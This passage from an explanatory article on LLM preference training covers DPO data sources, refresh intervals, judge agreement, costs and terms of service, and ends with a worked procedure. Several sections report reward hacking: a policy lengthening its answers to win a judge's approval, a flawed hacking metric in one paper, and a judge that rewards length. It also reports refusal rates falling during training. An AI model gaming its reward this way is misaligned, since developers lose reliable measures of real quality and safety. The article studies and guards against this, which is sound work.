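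The students that needed help gave the chosen solutions the lowest average log-probability before training, which a developer can measure in advance with one pass over the data. The earlier objections to the claim that DPO can "never" learn rare answers still hold, but DPO did fail to learn them in this case. For Gemma, plain fine-tuning on the correct solutions in the archive to which Gemma assigned the highest probability scored 4.7 points higher than the warm start followed by DPO. Tiwari and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

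### How often to refresh the answers

A policy that learns from its own answers needs new ones from time to time. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on answers generated by a copy of the policy. In separate runs, they updated the copy every 1, 5, 10 or 100 training steps, or never. A program checked answers to maths problems, and a reward model scored answers to ordinary requests.

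| Copy of the policy updated | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | – | 78.7% |
| Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Even the answers in the "never" row came from the starting policy, so the differences between rows come from how fresh the answers were, not from using another model's answers. Updating every 10 steps gave nearly all the benefit of updating every step. The standard errors of 1.0 to 1.6 points are too large to rank the short intervals.

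Refreshing every 100 steps worked for maths but not for ordinary requests. The ordinary-request task had only 1,000 prompts, and the policy went through all of them every 32 steps, so 100 steps meant about three passes with responses from an outdated copy of the policy. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to when to refresh. Doubling the learning rate can also move a policy about twice as far in the same number of steps. It makes more sense to measure how far the policy has moved since the last refresh, for example by KL divergence, and to sample again when that distance exceeds a limit that worked in a pilot.

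With fresh data, the policy also learned unwanted ways to score well with its judge. Its answers to ordinary requests kept getting longer, and Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which version of the model to keep. Online training on those requests alone cut the MATH-500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, while mixing in maths problems from the start raised it to 57.3%.

### Does a cautious first stage make the second riskier?

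The usual plan for a weak model is to train on fixed data first and fresh data later, which assumes that the first stage leaves the policy in good condition for the second. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that a cautious first stage can leave it in poor condition instead. They trained Qwen3-14B on UltraFeedback with DPO at three values of $\beta$, which controls how closely the policy is held to its reference. They then trained each version online against three small reward models and compared the rewards with accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward without getting better, rose with $\beta$, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

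The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The same $\beta$ also set the penalty strength in the online stage, so we can't tell from the result which stage was responsible. The team ran each setting only once, and three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the ordering isn't strong evidence. The lowest $\beta$ was 0.31, while Sun and Zhou and their colleagues used 0.01, so all three policies were cautious by ordinary standards.

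The measure of hacking has a flaw. It divides the current reward and accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and counts only the times when the reward ratio is higher. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the difference fell to about minus three million. This would happen if the measured accuracy started at zero, because the formula then divides by a tiny constant. Any later correct answer would put the accuracy ratio so far ahead that the measure could not detect hacking, so this run may look safest only because its measured accuracy started at zero.

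Sahoo and colleagues' explanation also fails. They argue that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's answers less varied, but their own proof shows that variety rises with $\beta$, and the answers of the three policies were almost equally varied when measured. Developers can conclude only that staying near the reference policy does not guarantee protection against later reward hacking, so the online stage needs its own tests.

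### Costs and conditions of use

Generating fresh answers takes computing time. Tiwari and colleagues cite an estimate that it took 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to OLMo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model. With the roughly 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each round requires about 122,000 answers at two per prompt, 306,000 at five, and 12 million at 200. A longer refresh interval saves time because separate machines can generate the next answers while training continues, but it reduces the number of answers needed only if the policy reuses them.

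The number of calls to the judge depends on the format. Scoring five answers takes five calls, while comparing every pair takes 10. For 200 answers, scoring takes 200 calls and comparing every pair takes 19,900. Using people to check a judge is practical, but using them to replace it rarely is. At three minutes per comparison, 300 pairs take 15 hours and 61,000 pairs take about 3,000 hours.

Proprietary models also change over time. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the average score GPT-4 gave to identical answers on MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, could vary by up to 0.1 at different times, even with random sampling turned off. On the stored pairs, the average scores for DPO and WPO differed by 0.04 or less. Providers also retire old versions, after which nobody can extend a dataset with the same judge. It helps to record the exact version and keep a few hundred labelled pairs to measure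 how closely a replacement agrees with the old model before combining labels from the two.

Terms of service can rule out a data source. OpenAI and Anthropic have barred customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. Verdicts and scores are outputs too, so the restriction may still apply when the policy writes its own answers and another company's model only judges them. Terms vary between providers and products and change over time, so a developer needs to read the version in force when collecting the data and keep a copy with the dataset. Some open-weight models' licences also set conditions for models trained on their outputs.

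### A procedure

A developer can turn these findings into a series of cheap checks before committing to a source.

1. Run a small pilot of each permitted source, with the same prompts, judge and number of pairs. Include a mixture, and sample at least five answers per prompt from the policy. Run a second short round as well, because a source that loses in round one can win in round two, as Zephyr's own answers did. Sun and colleagues' comparison of new and stored answers is a quick first guess, but the pilot should decide.
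2. Test the judge on the policy's current answers. People who know the subject label a few hundred pairs, and the developer counts how often the judge agrees. Agreement on stored pairs isn't enough. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a Qwen2.5-0.5B judge trained on fixed data labelled a stronger policy's new answers, and the policy did much worse than one trained with a dedicated reward model. The judge was also tiny, so the unfamiliar answers may not have been the only reason.
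3. Train a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers by length, formatting and stock phrases. If it does nearly as well as the judge, the policy can probably satisfy the loss by changing its style.
4. Set a refresh interval by trying a short and a long one in the pilot, and use the longest that doesn't lower the result. Repeat the second and third checks at some of the refreshes.
5. Choose the stopping tests before training starts. They should cover safety, factual accuracy and skills that the preference data leaves out, with a judge unrelated to the one used in training. Stop when one of them gets clearly worse, even if the reward is still rising.

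Suppose a weak policy has 3 billion parameters and has had supervised fine-tuning on travel questions. Its answers win 25% of comparisons with stored answers from several larger models. Before preference training, it wins 12% of 800 test comparisons against a fixed opponent. A pilot run on its own answers raises this to 13%, and one on the stored pairs raises it to 19%. The standard error of a difference is about two points, so the one-point gain could easily be noise, but the six-point gap between the two pilots is unlikely to be.

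The judge agrees with the trusted labels on 80% of stored pairs but only 62% of the policy's own pairs, perhaps because both of the policy's answers are often wrong. If the judge's mistakes are random, the signal in a label is proportional to $2a-1$, where $a$ is the judge's accuracy, and the number of pairs needed is proportional to $1/(2a-1)^2$. About six times as many of the policy's own pairs would therefore be needed to give the same information as the stored pairs, since $(0.60/0.24)^2=6.25$.

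The stored pairs are therefore the better start. If the policy gives their chosen answers a very low average log-probability, the developer fine-tunes it on those answers before running DPO. After DPO, the policy wins 55% of the comparisons with stored answers, and the judge agrees with new trusted labels on 74% of the pairs of the policy's own answers. These results justify a second pilot and, if that pilot confirms the change, a switch to fresh answers. If the judge's agreement had stayed at 62%, the developer would do better to find another judge than to generate more answers. Letting the policy grade itself would be even riskier, despite the safeguards for self-grading described earlier.

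Suppose a strong policy has 30 billion parameters and earlier preference training, and wins 68% of comparisons with the same stored answers. In the pilot, training on the policy's own answers does six points better than training on the stored ones, and the judge agrees with people on 81% of the pairs the policy generated. But a classifier given only the answers' lengths picks the chosen answer 75% of the time. The policy wrote both answers in each pair, so the judge must be rewarding length. The developer selects pairs of similar length and checks that the judge still agrees with people on those. The developer also refreshes every 10 steps, having found no difference from refreshing at every step.

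Unsafe requests need a separate source of preference pairs. The policy refuses nearly all of them, so most of its own pairs would compare two refusals. Training on such pairs made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse less often in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. For these prompts, the developer uses stored pairs that contrast a refusal with a compliant answer, and leaves out the openings written by another model.

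After 600 steps the reward is still rising, but in blind comparisons people like the answers no better than those from step 400. The refusal rate on 500 held-out unsafe requests has also dropped from 95% to 90%, a difference of about three standard errors. So the developer goes back to the step-400 version.
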